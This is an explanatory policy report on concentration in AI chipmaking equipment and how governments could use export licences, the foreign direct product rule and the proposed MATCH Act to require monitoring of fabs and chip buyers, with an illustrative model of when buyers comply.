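# Using chip-equipment suppliers to enforce export monitoring on buyers

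## Which firms make the machines for advanced chips, and what do buyers need from them?

A small number of companies in a few countries make nearly all the specialised chips that artificial intelligence runs on, and even fewer companies make the machines that produce those chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only one that builds the equipment for printing the finest circuit patterns, and a handful of American and Japanese firms supply most of the other machines that a chip factory needs. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have used their control over this equipment to keep advanced machines out of China. Instead of blocking a sale outright, a government could allow it on condition that the buyer accepts monitoring, such as factory inspections or checks on where chips have ended up.

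Toolmakers are the companies that make the machines used in fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers. A foundry is a company that runs fabs to make chips to other companies' designs. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* puts the equipment market at $136.2 billion in 2025, with ASML first at $27.5 billion, followed by Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. Tokyo Electron is Japanese, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American.

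### From a design to a data centre

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) follows an AI chip, or accelerator, from design file to installation. Engineers at a company such as Nvidia or AMD, both American, lay out billions of transistors with software from Synopsys and Cadence in the United States or from Siemens EDA, part of Germany's Siemens. Nvidia pays foundries, namely TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, to make the chips it designs.

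The foundry turns the design into a physical chip one layer at a time. It starts with a disc of very pure silicon, often from the Japanese firms Shin-Etsu or SUMCO. A deposition machine lays a thin film on the disc, and a coater/developer spreads a light-sensitive chemical called resist over the film. The lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the resist, and an etching machine then cuts that pattern into the film underneath. Polishing machines flatten the surface for the next layer, while measurement and inspection machines catch defects and misalignment. The foundry repeats this cycle many times. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from an AI policy think tank, describes hundreds of steps on dozens of different machines, while Marciniak cites an OECD figure of more than a thousand steps.

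American toolmakers lead in most of these steps, though not in lithography. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculated 2024 market shares by the supplier's home country from company-reported revenue. US firms, chiefly Applied Materials and Lam Research, have around three-fifths of the market in both deposition and dry etching (the type of etching that matters most for advanced chips). Chinese firms have a small but growing share of each. Japan's strongest position is in coater/developers, where Envalith, an investment research firm, puts Tokyo Electron's 2025 market share at 91%. KLA dominates measurement and inspection, but estimates of its share differ. The University of Iowa's Henry Fund (2026) puts it at about 60%, while 24/7 Wall St.'s *KLA Is Gaining Share as AI Chip Complexity Drives Up Yield Costs* (2026) puts it at 73.8%. Both sources are written for investors,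 and they probably define the market differently.

Marciniak points out that a fab needs a complete production line, so one class of machine is of little use if another essential class is missing. A country can therefore hold a strong position if it leads in just one essential production step.

TSMC, the largest of the foundries that buy these machines, took a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC had 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These figures cover chips of every generation, including the cheap ones in cars and appliances, so they understate Taiwan's share of the most advanced chipmaking.

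The processor still needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed right beside it. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron make this memory in quantity, and their ranking can change quickly. Samsung's market share rose from 21% to 33% in a single quarter of 2026, as Park Ji-eun (2026) reported for the Korean outlet iNews24. Kwon Seo-ah (2026), also for iNews24, relayed an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein that Samsung had overtaken SK Hynix by the third quarter. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC also does about 90% of this work, according to the economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on concentration in the AI supply chain.

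Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, such as Hon Hai (Foxconn) and Wistron, then build the packaged chips into servers. The servers end up in data centres owned by companies like Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

| Step | Leading suppliers and their shares | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Top three firms 74% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| AI chip design | Nvidia about 86% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
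| Lithography machines, all types | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | 2024 | CSET |
| Coater/developers | Tokyo Electron 91% | 2025 | Envalith |
| Deposition machines | US 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% | 2024 | CSET |
| Dry etching machines | US 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% | 2024 | CSET |
| Polishing machines | US 60% | 2024 | CSET |
| Measurement and inspection | KLA 60% to 74% | 2025–26 | Henry Fund; 24/7 Wall St. |
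| Foundry manufacturing | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | Q2 2026 | Focus Taiwan; Evertiq |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Q2 2026 | Park |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC about 90% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Cloud services | Top three firms 63% | 2025 | Akimitsu |

### EUV and immersion DUV lithography

Lithography largely determines how small the features on a chip can be, and two types of lithography machine matter for advanced production. Both print with light, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nanometres and sharpen the image by passing the light through a film of water just above the wafer. The industry also calls these machines ArF immersion scanners, after their argon fluoride lasers.

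A fab without EUV can still make some advanced chips by splitting a fine pattern into several coarser ones and printing them in turn, with extra deposition and etching in between. Each added pass takes machine time and brings another chance of misalignment, so the fab produces fewer good chips at a higher cost. SMIC reportedly made 7-nanometre chips for Huawei's phones this way, as Lin notes in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*. ("7-nanometre" refers to a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean newer generations.) The method does not work for the very latest generations, which require EUV according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *ArF immersion scanners*.

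Only ASML sells EUV machines, which cost up to nearly $400 million each, according to IAPS. ASML and Japan's Nikon both sell immersion DUV machines, but Nikon is a minor supplier, with 9% of the market according to Lin, based on data from around 2021.

### Putting a number on concentration

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all suppliers' market shares in per cent. A market with one supplier scores 100 squared, or 10,000, which is the maximum. A market with three equal suppliers scores about 3,333, because each share is 33.3% and its square is about 1,111. US competition authorities regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

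Akimitsu applies the index to the whole AI supply chain. For advanced packaging, squaring TSMC's 90% share gives 8,100. This is a lower bound because the data do not break down the other 10% of the market by firm, but that 10% would add only 100 points even if a single rival held all of it. EUV lithography scores the maximum of 10,000, whereas cloud services score only 1,410. In general, concentration in Akimitsu's figures rises steeply from the data centre back towards the factory and its machines.

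Squaring market shares gives large suppliers extra weight, so the index changes when shares shift between firms, even if no firm enters or leaves. Akimitsu calculates an index of 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory from 2025 shares. Shares for the second quarter of 2026 give about 3,900. This drop does not help a buyer that cannot get memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron.

The same index can also be calculated by country, which matters because governments grant the export licences. Using CSET's shares, lithography scores about 6,500 and deposition about 4,100, both below the maximum. The American share of deposition is large, but Japanese, Dutch and Chinese firms together sell more than a quarter of the machines. How far any of those machines could replace an American one is a technical question that the index doesn't address.

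A high score also doesn't by itself make a chokepoint, meaning a step that very few firms can perform and that buyers cannot soon replace. Lin gives the example of wafer handlers, the machines that move wafers around. Japan had 88% of that market, which would score at least 7,700. But the technology is relatively simple and firms in five other countries, including China, already make it, so a buyer who lost the Japanese supply could probably find another. EUV would be harder to replace. According to IAPS, ASML needed 17 years and €6 billion of research to bring it to market.

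Akimitsu also argues that losing an input can do far more harm than a rise in its price. When the price rises, the cost of the finished product rises roughly in proportion to the input's share of that cost, so doubling the price of an input that makes up 1% of the cost adds only about 1% to the total. Losing the input altogether stops production. The argument is about minerals such as gallium, and price matters more for machines, since IAPS estimates that equipment accounts for 70 to 80% of the $10–20 billion it takes to build a fab. But if a government forbids the sale of a machine, the buyer still cannot get it by offering more money.

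### Three kinds of buyer

"Buyer" can mean quite different companies in this supply chain, and what they need from their suppliers differs as well.

TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix, Micron and SMIC all buy chipmaking machines, and after delivery they need parts and skilled maintenance for as long as the machines run. ASML (2026) reported €32.7 billion in sales for 2025, of which €8.2 billion, a quarter, came from machines already installed. It sold 300 new lithography systems that year, few enough for a supplier or a government to track each one, whereas chips are too numerous for that.

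Toolmakers depend on these customers in turn. Chinese buyers spent $38 billion with the five largest toolmakers in 2024, or 39% of those companies' revenue, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP. Any condition that drives such buyers away would therefore cost the toolmakers sales.

Chip designers such as Nvidia buy manufacturing, so they don't need to deal with ASML. Nvidia needs capacity at a foundry, memory from one of three firms and a place in the queue for packaging, and it has to arrange all of these together. Moving to another foundry is slow because the design software, the libraries of circuit components and the foundry's process have to work together.

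The third kind of buyer, mostly cloud companies and AI developers, wants finished chips. Many of them buy through server makers such as Dell or Supermicro. They are the most numerous group and the furthest from the toolmakers in the supply chain. They also find it hard to switch suppliers, since software written for one company's chips may need rewriting for another's.

A company can belong to more than one group. Google designs its own AI chips and also buys Nvidia's, while Samsung buys machines for its fabs and sells both memory and foundry services. The groups describe a company's role in a particular sale, which matters for monitoring because a condition on the sale of a machine binds the fab that signs for it. The condition applies to a chip designer only if the fab includes it in their contract, and to a data centre's owner only if the designer or server maker also includes it in theirs.

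### Licences, re-exports and the Entity List

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes most of the rules and makes most of the decisions. Many goods need no licence. A sale may require one because the item is sensitive, such as an EUV machine, or because of who the buyer is or what the buyer intends to make.

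The rules that BIS issued in October 2022 are the clearest example of how the item and its intended use work together. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* (2023), from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains them in detail. For SMIC's fabs making 14-nanometre chips, BIS would review any application to sell equipment with a "presumption of denial", in practice a ban. SMIC's fabs making older types, such as 28-nanometre chips, could still buy general-purpose machines without a licence, but not the machines that only advanced production requires. Foreign-owned fabs in China, such as those of South Korean companies, could get advanced machines after a case-by-case review. Because the same general-purpose machine could be lawful in one SMIC fab and unlawful in another, enforcing the rules depends on someone knowing where the machine is and what it is making.

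A re-export is a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. If a fab in Singapore buys an American etching machine and later sells it to a fab in China, US law can require a licence for the second sale even though it takes place outside the United States. The United States also claims authority over some goods made abroad with American technology, under the foreign direct product rule.

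The Entity List is the BIS list of organisations to which exports of specified goods need a licence. Huawei is on it. BIS added Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's leading lithography firm, in December 2022, and Hwatsing, a Chinese maker of polishing machines, two years later. Sellers have to check the list before they ship, and a listed organisation may find even ordinary equipment hard to get.

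The Netherlands and Japan run their own export licensing systems. ASML therefore needs a Dutch license to export an EUV machine, whatever BIS decides, and in 2019 the Dutch government stopped granting licenses for sales to China.

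## When does a sole supplier give a state the power to demand monitoring?

When the Dutch government stopped licensing EUV sales to China, it kept the machines out of Chinese fabs but learned nothing new about what those fabs were making. Blocking supply does not by itself give a government information about the buyer. To get that information, the government would have to offer supply to buyers who agree to be monitored.

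### Cutting buyers off and watching what they do

The best-known account of this kind of power is *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019). They observe that global networks for money and data tend to centralise. Banks want to join the payment system that other banks already use, and a large system is cheaper to run per transaction, so most of the traffic passes through a few hubs. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency and profit, but a government with legal authority over a hub can use it to pressure other countries, which Farrell and Newman call weaponized interdependence.

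A government with power over a hub can use it in two ways. In the chokepoint effect, the government cuts an opponent off from the hub or penalises the opponent for using it. In the panopticon effect, the government collects information from whatever passes through the hub. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's Panopticon, a building designed so that a few people at the centre could observe everyone else.

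Governments have used SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks, both to monitor payments and to cut off banks. By 2016 it served about 11,000 financial institutions and carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year. In 1992 SWIFT refused to give its records to an international body that fights money laundering. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records by subpoena, which was easier because SWIFT kept a copy of its data in Virginia. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, required SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. Lifting that ban became one of Iran's priorities in the negotiations over its nuclear programme.

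US intelligence agencies collected enormous amounts of internet data from American companies and cables, but the government rarely tried to cut other countries off. Farrell and Newman attribute this restraint partly to strategy, since several administrations wanted an open internet, and partly to law, since the government had few means of ordering technology companies to exclude anyone. They conclude that a state needs suitable domestic institutions, as well as authority over a hub, to use this kind of power.

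A monopoly on chipmaking equipment gives the supplier little information about what buyers do with it. SWIFT has a record of a payment because the instruction passes through its system, but a fab's wafers do not pass through ASML. ASML knows which machines it sold and to whom, but its sales records don't show which chips a fab has printed with them or who bought those chips. Its engineers may learn more when they maintain a machine, but that information comes from servicing, not from the monopoly on sales. A government that wants the panopticon effect here has to use the chokepoint, by withholding the machine until the buyer accepts inspection or reporting.

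### Does the theory fit chip machines?

One objection is that people apply the theory too widely. Drezner complains that in public commentary "anything and everything has been weaponized" (*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, 2020, the introduction to a book of responses to Farrell and Newman). Many cases are ordinary dependence of one country on another, which the economist Albert Hirschman analysed in 1945. His test, as *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) summarises it, was how well a country could find other buyers and sellers if a trade relation ended. Drezner argues that countries can escape this dependence more easily than they can leave a network that everybody else uses.

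This objection partly applies to toolmakers. An EUV machine does not become more useful to one fab because other fabs own one, at least not in the way a payment system does. ASML's position rests mostly on technology that is very hard to copy, so Hirschman's test probably fits ASML better than the comparison with SWIFT.

Beaumier and Cartwright (2024), in *Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, defend the network view by dividing the chip industry into four linked networks: design, materials, manufacturing equipment and assembled chips. The United States accounted for only 13% of trade in assembled chips in 2019, against 53% for China. It was central only in design, which they measured mainly by patent citations. They argue that a state can use its hub in one network to pressure whoever controls a hub in another, and that the United States used its position in design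 to restrict who could buy finished chips. Their finding that the United States is marginal in equipment seems to conflict with CSET's figures, which give US firms about 60% of several machine markets. This is probably because Beaumier and Cartwright counted trade between countries, while CSET counted revenue by the supplier's home country. Revenue by home country is usually more relevant to export controls, because the home government can give orders to the company.

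Drezner makes a more damaging criticism, arguing that control of a hub makes governments more likely to attempt coercion but no more likely to succeed. The first Trump administration's financial sanctions on Iran and Venezuela did not produce concessions, although the threat of penalties did work on European allies. Older research found that sanctions work best when the demand is clear and the two sides expect little future conflict. A country that expects more disputes will resist even a small demand, since giving in would weaken its position next time. These findings suggest that monitoring would be hard to impose on Chinese fabs. A requirement to report where machines are is at least a clear demand, but the United States and China certainly expect further conflict. Drezner allows one possible exception, that better information may help governments aim their measures more precisely.

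*Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) raises a different problem, which is that Farrell and Newman derive a target's response from its position in the network and leave out its internal politics. A fab's managers might accept inspectors to keep their machines running, while their government forbids it. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, used language models to analyse company earnings calls and analysts' reports, and their results suggest that responses do differ. Western firms largely reported complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China, while Chinese firms reacted to the chip controls by spending more on research at home. Earnings calls record what managers want investors to hear, so this is weak evidence about what companies do in secret.

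Farrell and Newman accept that using a hub as a weapon encourages others to leave it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how customers began looking for other suppliers after a June 2026 directive restricted access to frontier AI, and argues that repeated coercion speeds up the search.

### What leverage requires

Under any version of the theory, a government can demand monitoring only if five conditions hold. The buyer must have no good substitute and must still need something from the supplier after the sale. The government must have authority over the supplier, be able to detect cheating, and be believed when it threatens to stop supply.

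EUV clearly has no substitute, since only one firm makes it. For other machines, market share is only a rough guide to how hard a supplier is to replace. Marciniak also considers switching costs, stocks of goods already bought, the time a factory needs to approve a new supplier, and the time needed to build new capacity. Stocks matter because a fab with two years of spare parts can ignore a threatened cutoff for a while.

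Clayton and colleagues argue that a supplier's power falls quickly once buyers have an alternative. A supplier with 95% of a market has much more power than one with 85%, because the extra 10% available elsewhere can be enough for a medium-sized country to get by. After 2014 Russia developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones, which helps explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. It is less clear that this applies to chip machines. China is a very large buyer, and a toolmaker with a tenth of the market cannot suddenly supply everyone. The substitute also has to be good enough for its step in production, or the whole production line suffers.

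Authority over suppliers is often divided among governments. In October 2022, the United States could order its own toolmakers to stop selling to China, and CSIS counted eleven types of advanced machine in those rules that had no foreign substitute. But CSIS judged that Dutch or Japanese firms could have helped China recover in as little as a year or two, while China on its own would probably have needed decades. Without American competition, those firms might have found it worthwhile to develop the missing machines. Washington therefore needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to stop their companies from supplying replacements, and both agreed in January 2023. Agreeing to refuse sales does not automatically commit a government to impose monitoring, which each would have to write into its own licences or law.

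A chip machine differs from a raw material in how much the buyer continues to need the supplier. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020) separates goods that a country has to keep buying from technologies, such as stealth aircraft, that it does not. Germany needed a constant supply of nitrates for explosives, and Chile produced almost 80% of the world's supply, so the British blockade did serious damage. A chip machine falls somewhere in between, because the fab keeps it after delivery but still needs parts and maintenance, and may want the next model. The government wants to monitor what the buyer does after delivery, but its threat is strongest before then.

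Cheating is harder to detect with machines than with payments because the relevant facts are inside the buyer's factory. Under the 2022 rules, restrictions on general-purpose machines depend on what the fab makes, so an inspector who confirms that a machine is still at its declared address also needs to know whether the fab has moved to a more advanced process.

Finally, the buyer has to believe the threat. A toolmaker loses revenue when it cuts off a customer, and a government may hesitate to harm an ally's company or cause a chip shortage. Severe penalties can also be the hardest to use. Drezner recalls that American measures threatened to bankrupt Rusal, a Russian aluminium company, and ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, an outcome the administration had neither expected nor intended. A fab might reasonably doubt that a government would shut it down over a late report.

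Short licences are one way around this. Soon after the October 2022 rules, the US Commerce Department gave Taiwanese and South Korean companies one-year authorisations to keep buying equipment for their fabs in China, according to CSIS. When a permission expires by default, the government can stop supply by not renewing it.

### A simple model of compliance

The mathematical model of coercion in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) is built on the limit that a target will not accept demands that leave it worse off than losing access would. The target in the model either accepts the demands or rejects them and loses access, but a fab could also accept the monitoring and then cheat.

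The following model is an illustration and does not estimate anything about a real company. Suppose that supply is worth V to the fab, and that the fab could replace a share s of this value from elsewhere. Losing the supplier then costs it (1 − s) × V. If the fab cheats, d is the chance that someone detects it, and k is the chance that supply is then cut. Multiplying these together gives the loss that the fab should expect from cheating. If C is the cost of being monitored, the fab complies when

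C < d × k × (1 − s) × V.

V is 100 in every row of this table.

| Situation | s | d | k | Highest cost of monitoring the fab accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong leverage | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 64.8 |
| Supply easier to replace | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 28.8 |
| Cheating harder to detect | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 24.3 |
| Threat less believable | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 36.0 |
| All three weaknesses | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 6.0 |

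With strong leverage, the fab accepts monitoring that costs it almost two-thirds of the value of supply. In the last row, it accepts only monitoring that costs less than 6% of that value. Because the terms multiply, the threshold is zero when there is no detection (d = 0), even if the supplier is a monopoly. The formula also includes the other two conditions. A government without authority over the supplier has a low k, and a buyer that needs little after delivery has a low V.

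Open refusal is easy to detect, so d is 1 for a fab that refuses monitoring. With strong leverage, the fab would lose 0.9 × 0.9 × 100, or 81, by refusing, but an expected 64.8 by cheating. A fab that does not want to be monitored therefore does better to sign the agreement and break it, so a government should not be much reassured by a signature.

The cost C also varies between buyers. A fab that makes only permitted chips gives up some confidentiality and staff time when it accepts monitoring. A fab that secretly makes chips for a company on the Entity List would also lose that company's business, so the fabs that most need monitoring have the strongest reason to evade it. A government can lower C for honest buyers by protecting their trade secrets, but this does little to persuade the others to accept monitoring.

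A promise to keep supplying honest buyers may matter as much as the threat to cut off dishonest ones. The formula assumes that a fab which complies will keep its supply. If the fab believes it has a 50% chance of losing supply anyway, for political reasons, then honesty protects it only half the time and the threshold falls from 64.8 to 32.4. Clayton and colleagues reach a related conclusion with a model in which a dominant country can gain power by committing to limit its demands, because other countries then have less reason to build alternatives.

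The model treats s as fixed, which is an obvious weakness. A fab that expects to be threatened will spend money to raise s, so a government should not assume the situation in the first row will last.

### From the state to the buyer of chips

The buyer discussed so far has been a fab, but a government that wants to know who is using AI chips has to reach buyers much further down the supply chain, and its power weakens along the way. It can legally order a toolmaker to impose a monitoring condition, but after that each supplier has to write the condition into its own contracts, notice any breach, and be willing to lose a customer over it.

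Suppose a chip buyer's breach leads to a cut-off only if the designer, the fab and the toolmaker all act, and each acts independently 80% of the time. The chance of a cut-off is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Using that for k in the strong case lowers the threshold from 64.8 to about 37, even if the chance of detection stays the same. Detection would probably be less likely too, since the toolmaker has no dealings with the chip buyer.

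The punishment also becomes less proportionate further down the supply chain. If a cloud company broke its promises, stopping ASML from supplying TSMC, the world's largest foundry, would hurt all of TSMC's other customers. Nobody would expect a government to do that, so the threat would have little effect. A threat to cut off the cloud company's own supply of chips would be far more believable. A government therefore has good reason to monitor chip buyers through the companies that design and sell chips, and to use its power over toolmakers to monitor fabs.

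The coercing state could also approach the chip buyer's own government. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger compare coercing firms with coercing states in a separate paper. A company weighs only its own costs, which may be much smaller than the value of its cooperation to the coercing state, so a little pressure can be enough. A government will also consider the wider harm to its country, but it may be able to influence companies that the coercing state cannot reach.

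### Why refusing a sale is easier than supervising use

A government needs the seller's cooperation to block a sale, and the seller is usually subject to that government's laws or an ally's. Lithography machines are also few and large, so officials can check whether one has left the country. Monitoring how a machine is used also requires the buyer's cooperation for as long as the machine runs. Somebody has to inspect the fab, interpret evidence that may be ambiguous, and decide whether a breach is serious enough to stop supply.

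The American rules of October 2022 reflect this difference. The near-ban on machines useful only in advanced production covered every Chinese-owned fab in China, whatever it said it would make. BIS based restrictions on what the buyer would make only for general-purpose machines, where a complete ban would also have stopped production of older chips that Washington was willing to allow. CSIS notes that the case-by-case reviews for foreign-owned fabs in China took account of customers and compliance plans, which brings the reviews closer to a bargain over monitoring.

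However, a state that permanently bans sales of a machine can't use the supply of that machine to demand monitoring. Clayton and colleagues define a dominant country's power as the difference between what a target has if it accepts the demands and what it has if it rejects them. Under a permanent ban there is no difference, because the buyer gets nothing either way. A Chinese fab without EUV machines has no EUV supply to lose, so a government that wanted to monitor it in exchange for EUV would first have to offer to sell it a machine. The same fab may still depend on foreign parts for its immersion DUV machines, in which case a government could still threaten to stop supplying them.

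## Can a government set conditions on machines built in another country?

When BIS grants an export licence, it can attach conditions, such as regular reports from the exporter or a promise from the buyer to admit inspectors. ASML builds its lithography machines, which the industry calls scanners, in the Netherlands. The United States therefore needs a legal basis for requiring a licence before it can set conditions on them, since the exporter is Dutch and the machine may never pass through an American port. US export law provides that basis through rules covering the parts inside the machine and the technology used to make it.

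### A Dutch scanner with an American light source

ASML assembles its scanners in Veldhoven, but it gets light sources from Cymer, a San Diego company it bought in 2013. Under US regulations, a light source made in San Diego remains an American item wherever it goes. The finished scanner is a foreign item, so BIS has authority over it only if the machine meets one of two tests.

The minimum-US-content rule, which lawyers call the de minimis rule, compares the value of the American parts in a machine with the machine's price. The exporter counts only the parts that would need a licence if shipped to the same destination on their own. For China the usual threshold is 25%. Suppose ASML sells a scanner for $60 million that contains a $6 million light source and $3 million of other controlled American parts (these prices are invented). The American share is 9/60, or 15%, so ASML needs no US licence.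 If the light source on its own needed no licence for China, ASML would leave it out of the calculation and the share would fall to 5%.

This threshold was an early obstacle for Washington. When the first Trump administration wanted to stop ASML from selling an EUV machine to SMIC, officials reportedly found that less than 25% of the machine was American. BIS has since set the threshold at zero for some chipmaking equipment. A single controlled American part now brings such a machine under US law, so in the example the scanner's light source alone would be enough.

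The foreign direct product rule applies based on how an item was made, regardless of value. A foreign-made item can fall under US authority if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, for instance if it was built from American designs. The same is true if the factory that made it, or a major piece of equipment in that factory, is the direct product of American technology. BIS has written several versions of the rule, each for particular destinations or buyers, and a seller needs a licence only if both the item and the buyer fit the same version.

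The rule dates from 1959, but few people outside the field had heard of it until BIS applied a version of it to Huawei in 2020. That version covered the chips TSMC was making for Huawei in Taiwan, even if they contained no American parts, because TSMC's fabs used American machines. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

A scanner is a harder case than a chip because much of its technology is Dutch or German. In December 2024, BIS addressed this with new versions of the rule, under which a machine can be a foreign direct product if it contains a chip that is a product of American technology. A scanner has many chips in its sensors and controllers, and BIS presumes that they meet this condition because nearly every fab in the world uses some American equipment.

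For a scanner on its way from Veldhoven to a Chinese fab, the steps are now as follows:

1. BIS checks whether the scanner is a type of machine that the rule covers.
2. If it is, a single chip from a fab with American equipment is enough to meet the product test. The American light source offers a second route, through the zero threshold for US content.
3. BIS checks whether the destination or the buyer is one that the rule covers.
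4. BIS checks whether it has exempted the exporting country. If it hasn't, ASML needs a US licence.

By this reasoning, the United States could claim authority over almost any modern machine, since almost all contain chips. Most of the politics therefore concerns the fourth step.

### If the toolmaker refuses

If ASML ignored the rule and shipped the scanner without a US licence, BIS could fine the company and the Justice Department could prosecute it. ASML has factories in California and Connecticut and lists its shares on Nasdaq, so American courts could seize substantial assets.

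The United States could also block exports of the light source. BIS can require a licence for it without claiming authority over Dutch territory, because it leaves San Diego as an ordinary American export. A fairly natural way to impose monitoring through this part would be to allow light sources for scanners going to Taiwan and forbid them for scanners going to China, which would oblige ASML to account for where each one ended up. Washington would need Japan's help to do this for immersion machines, because the Japanese company Gigaphoton also makes light sources for them, but there is no other supplier for EUV.

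Under General Prohibition 10, a clause in the US export regulations, it is also illegal to sell, finance, move or service an item knowing that it was exported unlawfully. An engineer who knew this about the scanner and later repaired it in Shanghai would commit a new violation. Since October 2022, American citizens and residents have also needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, whoever employs them. Within days of that rule, ASML told its US staff to stop serving Chinese customers.

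The most severe penalty is a denial order, which forbids anyone to supply a company with goods under US jurisdiction. A denial order against ASML could stop production of the machines that Intel, TSMC and Samsung need, including those for their new fabs in the United States. Washington seems very unlikely to do this over a few scanners. Restricting particular parts and shipments is a much more credible threat. ASML has so far followed the American rules that apply to it.

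### How the Netherlands and Japan came to write their own rules

The United States got its first restriction on ASML through diplomacy. The Dutch government had given ASML a licence to ship an EUV machine to SMIC. American officials lobbied against the sale, and in 2019 the Dutch let the licence expire. Because this was a Dutch decision, the restriction didn't depend on how much of the machine was American.

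Both allies wrote broader controls after the January 2023 agreement, though neither government named China as the target. Japan's took effect that July and required licences for 23 types of equipment, including machines for lithography, etching, deposition and cleaning. The Dutch controls followed in September and covered ASML's newer immersion machines, starting with the NXT:2000i.

The Dutch controls initially did not cover the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i immersion machines, although a fab can use them to make advanced chips by repeating the printing steps. In October 2023 BIS claimed jurisdiction over these machines by setting the US-content threshold at zero for any intended for advanced production. The claim would lapse if the exporting country put the machines on its own control list. The Dutch government did so in September 2024, and ASML began applying for these export licences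 in The Hague instead of Washington.

In this exchange, the Dutch government recovered the power to decide on its own company's exports, and the US government got a wider licence requirement than its own. The Dutch requirement covers all exports of these machines outside the European Union, while the American one had covered only those for advanced fabs.

BIS repeated the approach on a larger scale in December 2024 with two new versions of the foreign direct product rule, one for chipmaking equipment going to China and a few other countries, and one for a group of Chinese companies on the Entity List. It then exempted exports from about thirty countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, which had controls of their own. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel got no exemption. The exemptions made the claim of authority useful for bargaining, because an ally that relaxed its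 controls would risk losing its exemption.

The exempted allies still did not match every American restriction. American toolmakers could not supply or service advanced Chinese fabs without a licence, while Dutch and Japanese toolmakers faced fewer restrictions on selling to those fabs and maintaining their machines. The MATCH Act aims to remove this difference.

### The MATCH Act as introduced

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would give allies a fixed period to adopt controls equivalent to America's. If they did not, the United States would apply its own controls to their machines. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman from Washington state, introduced the bill on April 2, 2026, with ten co-sponsors, half of them Democrats.

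The bill covers equipment that meets two tests. First, the United States must be able to claim authority over the machine or component, which it can do on the basis of any controlled American content or any chip presumed to come from American technology. Second, BIS and the State Department must find that no "country of concern" makes a comparable product in high volume, which is close to the definition of a chokepoint. The countries of concern are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the Secretary of State could add others.

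Whatever the agencies find, the list includes every immersion DUV machine, regardless of its accuracy, and the tools that etch and fill the vertical connections in stacked memory chips. It also includes cobalt deposition equipment and cryogenic etchers, which cut very deep holes at low temperature. The bill calls for countrywide controls on these machines, meaning the government would refuse every application to export them to a country of concern. BIS would no longer need to know whether an immersion machine was going to a fab that made advanced chips or one that made chips for washing machines.

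The bill makes an exception for fabs that already exist when it becomes law and belong to companies with headquarters elsewhere. Samsung and SK Hynix have such fabs in China.

The restrictions on covered facilities are wider still. They cover everything over which the United States can claim authority, including ordinary equipment. Any fab in a country of concern that makes advanced chips is a covered facility, with the same exception for existing foreign-owned fabs. So is any facility, whatever it makes, that belongs or has ever belonged to Huawei, to the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong, to the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or to any Chinese toolmaker. The bill also covers the facilities of their affiliates, joint ventures and research partners. This part of the definition has no exception for foreign owners, so a foreign company that has a research agreement with a Chinese toolmaker could apparently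 lose the exception for its existing fabs.

The bill defines servicing to include installation, repair, remote software updates, training and maintenance advice. The United States would require a licence for any servicing at a covered facility and refuse every application, which could gradually disable machines that Chinese fabs already own. Servicing is the main thing these fabs still need from foreign toolmakers, so a complete ban would leave governments with little to offer in exchange for monitoring.

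American diplomats would start talks with allies as soon as the bill became law, and the agencies would list the covered equipment and facilities within 60 days of that date. By day 150 they would have to certify to Congress that every allied country with relevant toolmakers had adopted equivalent controls, or name the countries that hadn't. BIS would then either claim direct authority over machines exported from those countries or restrict the use of American parts in the machines.

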